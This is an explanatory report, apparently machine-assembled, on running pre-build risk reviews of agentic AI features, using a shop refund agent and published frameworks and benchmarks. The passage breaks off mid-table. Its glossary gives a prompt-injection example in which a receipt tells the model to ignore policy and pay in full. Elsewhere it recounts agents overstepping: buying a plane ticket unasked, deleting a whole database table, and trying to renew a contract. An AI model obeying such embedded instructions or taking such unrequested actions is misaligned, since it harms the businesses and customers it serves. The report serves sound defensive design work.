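# Reviewing the risks of an agentic AI feature before building it

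## What the review decides and when it is held

A risk review of an agentic AI feature is a structured discussion that a team holds before building a feature in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions. The team decides whether the model should act at all, what it may act on, and within what limits. Such reviews became necessary when companies connected language models, the systems behind chatbots, to tools, which are programs that let a model change a database, send a message or move money. Most published methods for the review date from 2026 and are largely untested.

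Suppose an online shop runs a support chatbot that answers questions about orders. The product team now proposes that the model behind it should handle refund requests from start to finish. It would read the customer's complaint, look up the order, judge whether the shop's policy allows a refund, and pay the money. The reviewers have three questions to settle:

1. What is the worst the feature could plausibly do?
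2. Who will answer for it?
3. Does letting the model act gain enough over a simpler design, such as a web form with the refund rules coded behind it?

A review can reach different decisions about different parts of a proposal. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), includes a case study of Dayos, a business automation company that replaced its IT ticketing system with an agent (a system in which the model chooses its own steps). Before launch, Dayos scored every type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. The agent now handles password resets and similar requests, which make up 60% of tickets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it proposes a fix for an engineer to approve. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which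 includes security changes. The case study is the company's own account and gives no error rates.

People who run such reviews disagree about how readily they should refuse. Clinton (2026), in *Zero risk isn't the job*, advises reviewers to look for the conditions under which they would approve an agent. He is deputy security chief at Anthropic, which sells agents, and he argues that a flat refusal leads employees to connect agents to company systems without the company's knowledge. Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, put more weight on refusal and want teams to record each agent they turned down and why. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a team that turns down an agent can still build the feature another way. The shop, for example, could speed up its refunds with a better form.

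### The terms

| Term | Meaning | Example from the refund proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | A system in which a model chooses its own steps and tool calls in pursuit of a goal | The model decides whether to check the courier's records, ask for a photo or pay at once |
| Fixed workflow | A system in which code written in advance sets the steps, even if a model performs some of them | Code fetches the order, a model sorts the complaint into a category, and code applies the rule for that category |
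| Action space | Everything the agent's tools and permissions allow it to do, whether or not anyone expects it to | A payment tool with no upper limit allows a refund larger than the price of the order |
| Autonomy | How far the agent decides its own steps without a person's approval | The agent pays small refunds alone and waits for a clerk on large ones |
| Untrusted content | Any text or data the agent reads that an outsider could have written or altered | The customer's message and the receipt attached to it |
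| Prompt injection | Instructions hidden in content the agent reads, which it then follows in place of the user's | A line in the receipt tells the model to ignore the policy and pay in full, and it does |
| Least privilege | Giving the agent only the access its task needs | The agent can open the order in dispute but not the whole customer database |
| Residual risk | The risk that remains once safeguards are counted | With a cap on each refund, a dishonest customer can still collect several small ones |

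This report distinguishes agents from workflows by whether the model or code directs the process, following Anthropic's *Building effective agents*. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, instead treats agency as a matter of degree, measured by the complexity of the goal and the environment, how well the system adapts, and how far it runs without supervision. A reviewer needs the sharper distinction between agent and workflow because a team has to build one or the other. But IMDA observes that most business systems mix fixed rules with some autonomy, so it helps to ask who or what chooses each step in the proposal.

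Action space and autonomy vary separately. IMDA illustrates this with two software engineering agents. One can search and read any file on its own initiative but cannot change anything, while the other can browse the web and modify files but needs a person's approval at each step. In IMDA's scheme, the scope of an agent's actions affects how severe a failure would be, and its autonomy affects how likely one is. An approval step therefore doesn't make the worst case less severe. If the clerk approves a payment without looking, the uncapped payment tool can still pay out any amount.

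Reviewers have to read the agent's permissions to learn which actions it can take, because the team's intentions don't determine them. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) separates access from authorization, because a valid login may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it may take there. If a proposal says that the agent "handles refunds", it describes what the team wants, but the login may allow much more.

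### Why an agent's failure is different

If the chatbot misstates the refund policy, a customer or clerk can spot and correct the error without any change to the shop's accounts, but if an agent misapplies the policy, the money has already been paid out by the time anyone looks. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, call the chatbot's failure informational and the agent's operational. These categories overlap somewhat because people act on bad advice, but a person still has to act on the chatbot's mistake before it has an effect.

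Some actions cannot be undone. Shavit and colleagues imagine a user who asks an assistant to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. In a catalogue of agent failures by Microsoft's AI Red Team, cited by Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, someone asks an agent to "get rid of" one record, and it deletes the entire database table.

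Errors also build on one another. An agent that guesses at its second step which order the customer means bases every later step on that guess. Even if each step succeeds 98% of the time independently of the others, a ten-step task succeeds only about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰). Real agents sometimes catch their own mistakes and sometimes compound them, so the actual rate may be higher or lower, but the calculation shows why a low error rate per step can mislead.

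The agent's guess also usually goes unrecorded. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian point out that an agent tends to proceed silently, without logging what it did not know or giving a person a chance to step in. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) notes that an agent with less human oversight has more room to misread what the user wanted. A team that wants a person to be able to step in during the refund process has to design a point where that can happen.

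### Why the review comes before building

Before the refund agent is built, the team can remove its payment tool by deleting a line from the design. Afterwards, removing it requires new code, new tests and a difficult conversation with whoever promised customers instant refunds. Data access and the architecture are also easier to change before building. At that stage the team can still seriously consider a web form instead of an agent, but once the agent exists, switching to the form looks like throwing work away.

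IMDA recommends limiting an agent's tools and access at the planning stage, and prefers limits that the system enforces to instructions in the model's prompt. An access control blocks a tool even if the model doesn't follow an instruction not to use it. Such controls are part of the system's design, so they are easier to add before the design is finished.

The best evidence on what happens when safeguards come late is from *The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026), which is based on interviews of about an hour each with 35 IBM developers who had worked on risks in agentic products. Twenty-two said that safeguards raised engineering costs, ten said that they competed with business priorities, and nine described putting them off under time pressure. One developer's team had replaced keyword matching with an agent that wrote its own search queries, gaining flexibility "at a cost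 of repeatability". The same developer said the agent now ran as a "predefined workflow".

I would be wrong to read this as proof that early reviews work.

Lee and colleagues interviewed developers at a single company about their own conduct and did not compare teams that reviewed early with teams that reviewed late. The interviews do support the narrower claim that safeguards meet resistance once a product has a schedule and a budget.

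Reviewers can read a list of permissions without predicting how the agent will behave. The team knows least about that behaviour at this early stage, which is a fair objection to reviewing so soon. Eight of the developers in the same study were still trying to work out what agents could realistically do. Clinton advises limiting access and actions rather than relying on a belief about what today's model can do.

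Testing before launch and monitoring afterwards remain necessary, and IMDA treats each as a separate stage. Testers check whether the agent completes its tasks, follows policy and calls the right tools, but they can start only after the team has chosen an agent. Their scores can also hide the harm that a reviewer cares about most. Kapoor and colleagues (2025), cited by Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, found that graders for web agents gave a score of zero both to an agent that declined to proceed and to one that leaked a user's credit card.

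A review has the opposite weakness, since nobody can measure an error rate from a design. A review also goes out of date. In November 2025, Clinton's team moved an incident-response agent to a newer model and changed nothing else. During an incident, the agent prompted a second agent to write a fix, which it had never done before. A person reviewed the fix before it went live, and the team reconstructed the agent's reasoning from its logs.

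### The two errors it guards against

Arora and colleagues name two ways teams go wrong. One is unjustified agency, which means building an agent where a single prompted model, a fixed workflow or ordinary software would have done the job. If a handful of clear rules cover nearly all of the shop's refund requests, an agent that reasons about each one from scratch is probably an example.

Under-specified agency arises when a team has chosen to use an agent but nobody has stated what it may do, what it may remember, when it must hand over to a person, or what counts as success. The answers are then scattered through prompts and tool settings, where no reviewer will look for them. For example, whether a refund agent retries a failed payment, and how many times, is a decision about money, but a programmer may make it by accepting a default.

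A team that avoids one error can still make the other. It can write an excellent specification for an agent it never needed, or make a sound case for an agent and then give it an unlimited payment tool. Arora and colleagues therefore propose two documents. In the first, the Agency Justification Record, the team makes its case for an agent before choosing the architecture. The second is a policy that sets out what the agent may do alone, what needs approval and what is forbidden. They developed both in consultation with two senior practitioners, and say that trials on real systems are the next step.

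### How the practice developed

OpenAI's paper of December 2023, by Shavit and colleagues, already covered much of the safety side of such a review. It said that whoever deploys or uses an agent should assess whether the system suits the task, and it recommended requiring human approval for high-stakes actions and banning some others outright. It also said that at least one person or organization should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm an agent causes, but made no strong recommendation on how to arrange that.

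In a December 2024 post, Anthropic gave developers engineering advice to find the simplest solution that works, which "might mean not building agentic systems at all." Its reasons were mostly cost, delay and compounding errors. The post also listed customer support, including refunds, among the promising uses of agents, so it was not a general argument against them.

Version 1.5 of the framework from Singapore's IMDA, published in May 2026, drew on feedback from more than 60 companies. IMDA tells organizations to weigh risk against benefit for each use, and notes that fixed workflows may serve some uses better. In July, Clinton published the four questions that Anthropic's security reviewers ask, which concern untrusted content, permitted actions, the extent of possible damage, and whether anyone can see what the agent does. These questions are useful, but none of them covers whether the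 job needs an agent. Arora and colleagues' proposal from the same month centres on that question, so a team that wants to review both security and the need for an agent has to combine sources.

### Who attends, and the order of the steps

IMDA divides responsibility for agents among senior decision makers, product teams, cybersecurity teams and users. For a single feature, this means a small meeting. The refund review needs the product manager, an engineer who would build the feature, a security specialist, and a clerk who handles refunds today and knows which complaints are unusual. It also needs someone with the authority to accept the risk or stop the project, because otherwise the group can only give advice.

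The review also needs two participants who are easy to forget. The first is the owner of any system the agent will act on, here the payments team. One developer in Lee and colleagues' study depended on another team's tool that had a vulnerability, and fixing it was "not a priority for them". The second is someone assigned to argue for the simpler design, since the people proposing an agent are unlikely to do it well.

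The steps then run as follows:

1. Describe the job without mentioning an agent, and compare an agent with the simplest design that could do it.
2. If an agent is still in the running, list the worst plausible actions within its proposed action space.
3. Cut the action space and autonomy down, add safeguards, and judge the residual risk.
4. Name the person who accepts that risk and can stop the feature.
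5. Record the decision, the reasons for it, and the changes that would reopen it.

The comparison comes first because a team that settles on the web form can skip most of the rest. IMDA places the allocation of responsibility after the "green light" for deployment, but naming the owner earlier makes more sense here, since somebody has to accept the residual risk before deployment is approved. The team may also have to return to an earlier step because, as one of the IBM developers put it, "the more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is". If step 3 leaves the refund agent able to do little more than the form could, the team should go back to step 1.

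## Comparing the agent with simpler designs

The team should first describe the job without assuming a design. For example, the shop could write that a customer with a valid claim gets the right amount back quickly, and that the shop doesn't pay invalid claims. Any design that achieves this is a candidate. "An agent that handles refunds" doesn't work as a description because it already specifies an agent.

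One alternative is to eliminate the work. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with US cybersecurity agencies, advises organizations to consider reducing or eliminating low-value processes, since this may carry less risk than an agent. If the courier's records already show that a parcel is lost, the shop could refund the customer without waiting for a complaint, so it would not need a system to read one.

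### The range of designs

If the team can't eliminate the work, it can choose among at least seven designs. The table lists them in order of how much they leave to the model.

| Design | How it handles a refund | New ability | New failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain code | The customer picks a reason from a list, and code applies the policy | Applies the same rule every time, at almost no cost | The list has no entry for a valid but unusual claim |
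| One model call | A model reads the customer's message and picks the category | Copes with complaints in the customer's own words | The model misreads a message, or obeys an instruction hidden in it |
| Model call with retrieval | Code also fetches the order and the relevant policy for the model to read | Bases the answer on the shop's own records | The search returns an outdated policy, and the model relies on it |
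| Fixed workflow | Code runs several such steps in a set order, then pays | Finishes the whole job, with checks between steps | A misread message now moves money |
| Agent that only proposes | The model decides which records to check and recommends a refund, which a clerk pays | Follows a route that nobody wrote in advance | The model skips a check, or opens records it doesn't need |
| Agent that acts after approval | The agent prepares the payment and sends it once a clerk approves | Saves the clerk from entering the payment | The agent now has access to payments, and the clerk may approve without reading |
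| Agent that acts alone | The agent pays and tells the customer | Works at any hour without staff | Nobody catches a mistake before the money leaves, and the agent may repeat it across many customers |

The designs lower in the table aren't always more dangerous. A fixed workflow that pays out on one misread message can lose more money than an agent that only makes recommendations. People arguing about "workflow or agent" also tend to forget that a team can put a clerk's approval at the end of a fixed workflow.

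Most jobs don't need the designs in the lower half of the table. Anthropic tells developers that improving a single model call with retrieval and worked examples is usually enough for many applications. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends starting with workflows and moving to agents only when a task needs open-ended exploration or its steps must be chosen along the way. One reason to start with a workflow is that it can have gates, which are checks in code between model calls. In the refund workflow, a model might extract the order number, and code would then confirm that the order belongs to this customer before the workflow continues. An agent can run the same check, but it may skip it unless code forces the check to run.

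The largest change is from the fixed workflow to the agent. OpenAI illustrates it with an invoice system. Conventional software checks each invoice against its rules and stops when something falls outside them. An agent doing the same work notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse, infers that renewing it would keep the invoices moving, and tries to pay. The vendor and amount may be within its limits, but nobody asked it to enter into a contract. The shop would want an agent because it can continue when the rules don't cover a case, so the shop can't expect to get that ability without this kind of failure.

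The difference between proposing an action and acting after approval matters more than it may seem, because it changes what the user has to do. A clerk who pays a refund by hand has to open the order and type an amount, but a clerk approving an agent's refund only has to press "approve". *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), a framework by Feng and colleagues, ranks agents by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. It lists how to prevent "user disengagement and meaningless approvals" as an open question for the approver role.

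Some designs don't fit the table. In one pattern that Anthropic classes as a workflow, developers write the overall structure, but a central model determines how to split the task and passes the parts to other models. A reviewer should treat the splitting step as agentic, whatever the team calls it.

### One decision for each action

Just as Dayos decided separately for each type of IT ticket, a team can decide separately for each action within a single task. Research on automation has long made this kind of distinction. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces today's autonomy levels to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. Parasuraman and colleagues later refined the scale into a model that covers types of automation as well as levels, so a designer can automate one function heavily and another lightly.

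A refund involves several tasks. Finding an order is a database query, which plain code does best. Reading the complaint takes one model call. An agent might be worth using when the courier's records contradict the customer and someone has to work out what to check next. Once somebody has decided the amount, code can make the payment.

IBM's *Agentic workflow decision guide*, written for customers of its agent-building product, gives similar advice. It recommends an agent for steps that involve interpreting variable input, and deterministic steps (which give the same output for the same input) where the logic is fixed, the stakes are high or someone must be able to audit the result. It lists committing a financial transaction among the steps that must be deterministic.

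The Bank of Singapore built a system whose agents start only when a predefined workflow triggers them, according to a case study in IMDA's framework. The bank's staff have to write a memo on how each client acquired their wealth, based on tax filings, company reports and property documents. The agents now extract the figures, draft the memo and check it. People review the work after the documents have been processed and again at the end, and the agents make no decision about the client.

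The split can go down to single actions. Clinton describes settings that let an agent draft an email but never send one, or search records but never delete them. The usual mistake is to give an agent the whole process because one step needs it. But OpenAI warns that individually acceptable actions can combine into an effect nobody intended, so someone still has to review the feature as a whole.

### The Agency Justification Record

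The team can write this comparison down in the Agency Justification Record. A task is a strong candidate for an agent, Arora and colleagues write, when it meets most of six criteria:

1. **Open-ended task structure.** Nobody can reliably fix the number or order of the steps in advance.
2. **Unstructured context.** The work depends on ordinary language or ambiguous material that fixed rules handle badly.
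3. **Cross-system actions.** The task involves inspecting, updating or coordinating other systems as well as producing text.
4. **Evaluable progress.** Success criteria or intermediate checks let the agent or a supervisor notice a bad course before it does harm.
5. **Bounded risk.** The team can specify limits before launch, such as reversible actions, rate limits, approvals or human takeover.
6. **Advantage over baselines.** The team states in advance a measurable gain that would justify the added complexity, and plans how to verify it.

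Any of four conditions rules out an agent, no matter how many criteria the task meets: a fixed workflow already performs adequately, nobody can verify the outcomes, the actions are irreversible or high-stakes, or the team wants several agents because the division looks neat but has not shown that splitting the work helps.

Arora and colleagues fill in the record for two invented proposals. The first is a system that prepares hospital patients for discharge. A coordinating agent directs three others, which reconcile medication lists, deal with insurers and outpatient bookings, and draft the patient's instructions. The second is an agent that checks programmers' code changes against style rules and posts comments.

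| Criterion | Hospital discharge agent | Code review agent |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended task | Met: many exceptions, no fixed order | Not met: the steps are largely known |
| Unstructured context | Met: clinical notes and insurers' letters | Not met: structured changes, explicit rules |
| Cross-system actions | Met: patient records and insurers' systems | Not met: it only reads code changes |
| Evaluable progress | Met: staff can see whether each part is complete | Met: staff can see whether comments are accurate |
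| Bounded risk | Met: nothing is final until a clinician signs | Met: a developer checks each comment first |
| Advantage over baseline | Met: at least a 20% reduction in delays and medication errors over 90 patient episodes | Not met: little projected gain |
| Verdict | Build an agent | Use a prompted model |

The record is useful mainly because a team has to put its reasons in writing. It has a serious weakness as a scoring method because the six criteria test different things. Unstructured context is a reason to use a model instead of plain code, but a single model call can often read the material. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* also treats heavy reliance on unstructured data as a reason to use an agent. Its example is a home insurance claim, which a model in a fixed workflow can read too. Ordinary software has also moved data between systems for decades. If progress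 can be evaluated and risk is bounded, a team could supervise an agent but may not need one.

Open-ended structure directly separates an agent from a fixed workflow. Of the other five criteria, only advantage over baselines can do the same, and only if the baseline is a workflow. For example, a system that reads suppliers' invoices, matches each to a purchase order and pays it always follows the same steps, so a workflow would do. Yet a proposal to build it as an agent could meet the other five criteria and easily pass a test that requires "most" of the six. The condition about a fixed workflow might not stop it either, because Arora and colleagues refer to a workflow that "already performs adequately", and the company may not have built one. Reviewers should therefore require open-ended structure.

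A team can test that criterion by pulling about a hundred past cases from its own files and writing down the steps staff took in each. If a few sequences cover nearly all the cases, the team can code those sequences and leave the rest to people. If new sequences keep appearing, the argument for an agent is much stronger.

The discharge agent might not pass this test as easily as its record suggests. Its designers have already divided the work into three known parts, and they require the coordinating agent to refer unresolved conflicts to a clinician. A workflow with a model call for each part might do most of the job. The designers also need to justify using four agents, given the condition about neat divisions. Separate agents can have separate permissions, which IMDA lists as an advantage, but the record contains no measured gain over a single agent.

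The code review record has a smaller flaw. It marks the proposal as failing on cross-system actions because the agent only reads, but the proposed agent would also post comments. Two careful reviewers could disagree about that entry, and nobody has tested how often reviewers would agree.

Arora and colleagues consulted two practitioners, but both helped to shape the method, so they can't count as independent judges. Without a field trial, the only evidence for the method is its two examples, and the same people wrote the examples and the criteria. Both examples are clear cases, whereas difficult proposals will meet three or four of the six criteria.

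### Whether a high-stakes task can qualify

Taken literally, the condition about high-stakes actions rules out the discharge agent, since Arora and colleagues call the system safety-critical. They address this in their second document, the Agentic Delegation Policy, which forbids the agent to sign discharge orders, send instructions to patients or change standing medication orders. On this reading, the condition applies only to what the agent completes by itself, so the agent can still work in a safety-critical setting.

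That reading is reasonable. IMDA also recommends that a person approve final decisions in healthcare, but it doesn't exclude agents from the field. OpenAI uses the term "maximum completed effect" for the most consequential thing an agent can bring about before someone else makes an independent decision. If the agent can't sign, the worst it can do to the discharge itself is write a bad draft.

Other actions besides signing also matter. One of the three subordinate agents works with insurers' portals and booking systems. The policy allows the system to retrieve schedules on its own, but doesn't cover submitting requests to insurers or making and cancelling bookings. A wrong request could lead an insurer to refuse payment, and a cancelled appointment could delay a patient's care by weeks. The agent can't do part of its job without these actions, but if they are allowed, somebody has to decide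 whether they are high-stakes.

The signature also protects the patient only if the clinician finds the mistakes. If the agent leaves a blood thinner off the medication list, the draft still looks complete, and a clinician at the end of a shift may have no reason to reopen the chart. The clinician would then sign an order that contains the agent's error. Arora and colleagues acknowledge this problem and cite research finding that human oversight designed into a system is often missing when the system is used.

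Approval at the end also does not undo what the agent did earlier. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that reads sensitive customer files and drafts a message. A person can block the message, but the agent has already read the files.

The ban on signing removes only the most obvious objection. It also weakens the condition, which should hold however many criteria a task meets but now depends on how good the safeguards are. The bounded-risk criterion already covers that. A reviewer can make the condition strict again by rewording it to say that the agent may not complete any irreversible or high-stakes action without an independent human decision, and that any action missing from the team's list counts as forbidden.

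### Setting a threshold in advance

Nobody can measure an agent's advantage before the agent exists, so the sixth criterion is a commitment to run a test and accept the result. The commitment has to come early because, after months of work, almost any improvement will look like enough. Arora and colleagues argue that without this commitment, the decision to use an agent "cannot be falsified".

They give an example threshold but little guidance on how to choose one. For the refund feature, a team could proceed like this:

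1. **Choose one main outcome that the customer would recognise.** The time from a valid claim to the money arriving is a good one. The number of chats closed is a bad one, since an agent can raise it by paying everybody.
2. **List what must not get worse.** Here that means refunds wrongly paid and refunds wrongly refused.
3. **Name the design the agent has to beat.** It should be the best simpler design that the team would actually launch.
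4. **Set the size of the gain.** It has to repay the agent's extra running cost, supervision and risk.
5. **Fix the number of cases, the dates and the judges.** Otherwise the team can keep testing until it gets a good week.
6. **Write down what happens if the agent falls short.** Usually the team launches the simpler design.

The discharge example shows why the number of cases matters. Suppose patients currently leave ten hours late on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the delays vary) of ten hours. A 20% reduction would be two hours. If the hospital compares 90 episodes before the agent with 90 after, chance alone could shift the difference between the averages by about three hours either way. The agent could therefore pass the test without reducing delays, or fail it despite reducing them.

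A common rule of thumb for the number of cases needed in each group is:

n ≈ 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

With these figures, n is 16 × (10 ÷ 2)², or 400 episodes before and 400 after. Detecting a fall in medication errors from 20% of episodes to 16% would take even more, roughly 1,500 in each group by the same rule. The hospital's real figures may differ, but 90 episodes would be enough only if the delays varied much less than this or the agent helped much more. It is also unclear from the record whether delays and errors must both fall. An online shop with thousands of refund requests could collect enough cases more easily.

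A team can also build the simpler design first, launch it and measure it. It can then run the agent on the same cases in proposal-only form, with no access to payments, and compare its recommendations with what experienced clerks decided. This gives the team most of its evidence before the agent can do any damage. The team still needs a small live trial afterwards to learn how customers behave once they know an agent is paying.

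### How a weak baseline rigs the comparison

A threshold means little if the agent only has to beat a poor baseline, most commonly the way people do the job by hand today. Arora and colleagues designed the record to justify agents against simpler alternatives, but their own example threshold is a 20% reduction "over the current manual process".

Suppose the ten-hour delay falls to 8.2 hours with a fixed workflow that follows up on missing documents, and to 7.9 hours with the agent. The agent passes because it cuts the delay by 21%. But it saves 18 minutes, or about 4%, compared with the workflow, and it requires the hospital to give four agents access to patient records.

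Published success stories often compare agents with the manual work they replaced. Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents*, a guide for business customers, reports productivity gains of 20 to 60 percent at a retail bank where agents help write credit risk memos. Staff had spent weeks going through ten data sources by hand. The gains may well be real, but they don't show that the bank needed agents, since a fixed workflow might have gathered the same ten sources.

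Dayos, the automation company that sorted its IT tickets by risk, reports that replacing its old ticketing software saved $121,000 a year in licence fees. Any replacement would have ended those fees, and a self-service page might have handled the password resets.

A baseline can also be weak because it has a smaller budget. The same Anthropic guide reports that multi-agent systems outperformed single agents by 90.2% in internal research on complex tasks. It also reports that they use roughly 10 to 15 times as many tokens, the units of text that customers pay for. To find out whether the design or the extra tokens caused the improvement, a team would have to give the single agent the same number of tokens, perhaps by letting it make ten attempts and keeping the best.

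The guide's advice on starting simple has a related problem. It suggests that teams begin with an agent that does one thing well, whereas Anthropic earlier advised developers to begin with a single model call. A shop that followed the newer guide could compare agents fairly and still never consider its web form.

Other ways of biasing the comparison are harder to spot. The team may spend a month on the agent's prompts and an afternoon on those of the simpler design, or give the simpler design an older model. It may test only on the hardest cases, or count a case as the agent's success when a clerk had to repair it. Opponents of the agent can bias the comparison too, such as by praising a form that settles 70% of claims instantly while ignoring the hours clerks spend on the rest. The person assigned to argue for the simpler design should approve the baseline before the test begins, and the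 agent's developers should be able to check how the test treats the cases that the simpler design leaves unsettled.

### Building for models that keep improving

There is a good argument against this preference for simple designs. Clinton warns that a team designing for today's model will be behind by the time it launches, and he advises designing for the model expected in six months. He expects better models to make elaborate scaffolding (the detailed prompts and surrounding structure that make up for a model's weaknesses) obsolete. A team that also relies on that scaffolding for control will lose that control when it removes the scaffolding.

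The shop could easily make this mistake. It might spend four months building a workflow with a dozen branches because today's model confuses damaged goods with faulty ones, and then find that the next model can tell them apart. Workflows also need ongoing maintenance because customers keep bringing cases that nobody planned for. Each one means either another branch or more work for the clerks.

The branches that correct the model's confusion will go out of date like this, but the cap on payments and the check that the order belongs to the customer won't, because they record the shop's decisions and don't depend on how clever the model is. Clinton's own remedy is to limit an agent's access and actions, so he and the advocates of simple designs mostly agree on this point.

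Better models also improve the simpler designs. A single call may soon do what now takes a chain of five, which would make the agent harder to justify. A team can't tell in advance which design will gain more from the next model, so it should avoid locking itself into either. Anthropic recommends building with separate, replaceable parts. The shop could put its order lookup, eligibility check and payment code behind fixed interfaces that a workflow uses now and an agent could use later. If it also keeps the test cases from its comparison, it can rerun them when a new model comes out.

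A team that still wants to build the agent now because it expects a better model should record that expectation. It should list the cases today's agent gets wrong, say which ones the next model must get right, and set a date for checking. In the meantime, it can launch the simpler design.

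## How much agents gain over simpler designs in measured tests

Several research groups have compared agents to simpler designs on public test sets, usually with the same model in each design. In these tests, agents typically cost two to five times as much per case, and whether they succeed more often depends on the task. A team can use these results to judge what gain to expect before it sets its threshold.

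### Software repair

The best-known early comparison favoured the simpler design. In 2024, Xia and colleagues built Agentless, a fixed workflow that finds the faulty code, writes a repair and tests it. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, reports its results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, Agentless fixed 38.8% of the bugs, while SWE-agent, which lets the model choose its own commands, fixed 23.2%. But AutoCodeRover, which lets the model choose what code to search for, fixed 38.4% with the same model. SWE-agent's lower score may therefore be due to how it was built rather than to letting the model make choices.

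Agentless also cost less than SWE-agent, at under a dollar per bug compared with over a dollar and a half, though SWE-agent used an older model (*Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models*, 2025). In the same year that Agentless came out, Kapoor and colleagues warned in *AI Agents That Matter* that researchers who measured accuracy and ignored cost were building needlessly complex agents.

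Models have improved since then. With Claude Opus 4.7, a minimal agent called mini-SWE-agent fixes 82.0% of the same bugs. Both the model and the design changed, so this result doesn't show that agents have overtaken fixed workflows. The same problem affects a comparison between Agentless, which fixed 42.0% with DeepSeek V3, and mini-SWE-agent, which fixed 70.0% with the later V3.2.

One comparison counts against Clinton's expectation that better models will soon make elaborate scaffolding obsolete. *Unlocking Model Potentials Through Adaptive Multi-Agent Scaffolding for Efficient Issue Resolution* (2026) compares a multi-agent system with mini-SWE-agent on the same models. The multi-agent system fixed a larger share of the bugs, by 3.6 percentage points with MiniMax M2.5 and 8.4 points with GPT-5-mini. On a harder set of bugs, it gained 8.3 points with the much stronger GPT-5.4. The system's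 developers ran the comparison, and developers usually tune their own system more carefully than its rival, so the real gain is probably smaller.

### One model in three designs

Kumar, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems*, tested the three designs a team is most likely to consider. They spent about six weeks building fixed workflows for 19 tasks, then gave the same tools to an agent, and also had the model answer in a single call without tools. Every design used DeepSeek-V3.1.

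| Test | Fixed workflow | Agent | One model call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success on 19 tasks | 64% | 56% | 47% |
| Average cost per 100 cases | $0.70 | $1.66 | $0.44 |
| Questions about company accounts | 75% | 32% | 62% |
| Tax calculations | 50% | 15% | 11% |
| Tasks in patient records | 87% | 69% | 0% |
| Maths problems based on tables | 90% | 97% | 87% |
| Retail customer service | 52% | 56% | 11% |

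The workflow scored highest on 11 tasks, the agent on five and the single call on three. Each correct answer cost about 1.1 cents with the workflow, 3.0 cents with the agent and 0.9 cents with the single call, calculated as average cost divided by average success.

On the patient-record tasks, the single call scored zero because it had no tools for working with the records. The workflow had the same tools as the agent and did better than it, so the agent's gain over the single call came from the tools. A team that compared only the agent and the single call would wrongly conclude that it needed an agent. This is another reason to doubt the Agency Justification Record when it counts work across several systems in an agent's favour.

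The comparison probably favors the workflows, since Kumar and colleagues tuned each one by hand and gave the agent a default prompt. Many of the agent's tool calls failed because it wrote them incorrectly. On eight of the tasks, the researchers later gave an agent new tools that a model had derived from recorded runs. Its average success rose from 44% to 54%, close to the hand-built workflows' 55%. However, it now cost $11.17 per 100 cases against $0.49, although a single task accounted for most of that. The single call also improved with better prompts, averaging 56% across the full set of tasks, the same as the agent.

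When the researchers had a program write and revise workflows automatically, it solved three of the tasks with plain code that didn't use a model. On one of them, planning a trip, the code scored 100% at no model cost, while the agent had scored 16%. Such shortcuts are easier with test questions than with real customers because test questions follow a regular format. Still, a team could easily leave plain code out of its comparison because the job seems to require reasoning.

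The retail test is the closest to the shop's refund feature. Per hundred cases, the agent succeeded in four more than the workflow and cost $2.28 more, or 57 cents for each additional success. A clerk's time costs more than that, so running cost alone is a poor reason for the shop to reject an agent. But if the test had only a hundred or so cases, chance could easily produce a four-point gap. Both designs failed more than 40% of the time, so the shop couldn't let either one pay refunds on its own.

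### Document retrieval

Agents have had mixed results in systems that look up documents before answering. *Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues, 2026) compared a fixed workflow with an agent on four collections of questions and documents. The workflow checks whether a question needs a search, rewrites the question, searches, and sorts the results. The agent chooses when and how to use a single search tool.

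The agent rewrote questions better than the workflow did. Its searches scored an average of 55.6 out of 100 for ranking the relevant documents, against 52.8 for the workflow. Most of that lead came from general-knowledge questions, which vary the most. The agent was also slightly better at recognising which finance questions needed a search (98.8 against 95.7), but it was much worse at this on a fact-checking collection, where almost any statement could be a valid request (64.6 against 87.9).

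The workflow was better at picking out the best documents, scoring 49.5 against the agent's 43.9. The agent also did worse than a plain search with no extra steps, which scored 45.5. It could search again if the results were poor, but it did so only about 10% of the time, and about half the documents it got back were the same as before.

The agent processed 3.3 times as much input text as the workflow and took 1.5 times as long. Ferrazzi and colleagues recommend combining the two, so that the model rewrites the question but a fixed step always sorts the results. This supports deciding separately for each action how much autonomy to give the model.

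A team can also choose the design case by case. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a system called Adaptive-RAG that sends each question to one of three procedures, which take 0.35, 3.08 and 27.18 seconds. It sends 38% of questions to the slowest, so the average time is about 12 seconds, less than half what it would be if every question went there. According to the survey, researchers still need a sorting method that saves more than it adds in overhead and makes fewer mistakes than one fixed rule for every question.

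### Network repair

An agent had a clear advantage over a single call when Asadli, Hoffman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks*, tested both on 231 broken computer networks. Some of these networks have 200,000 lines of settings, and on average a fault changes less than 1% of the lines. Each network has a list of requirements, such as that one router must be able to reach another. The main measure is:

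fix score = restored ÷ (restored + still broken + newly broken)

The researchers also report the newly broken requirements as a share of the same total. These are the results for GPT-5 mini, where the checker is a program that simulates the network and reports which requirements hold:

| Design | Fix score | Newly broken | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model call | 33.9% | 13.3% | $0.018 |
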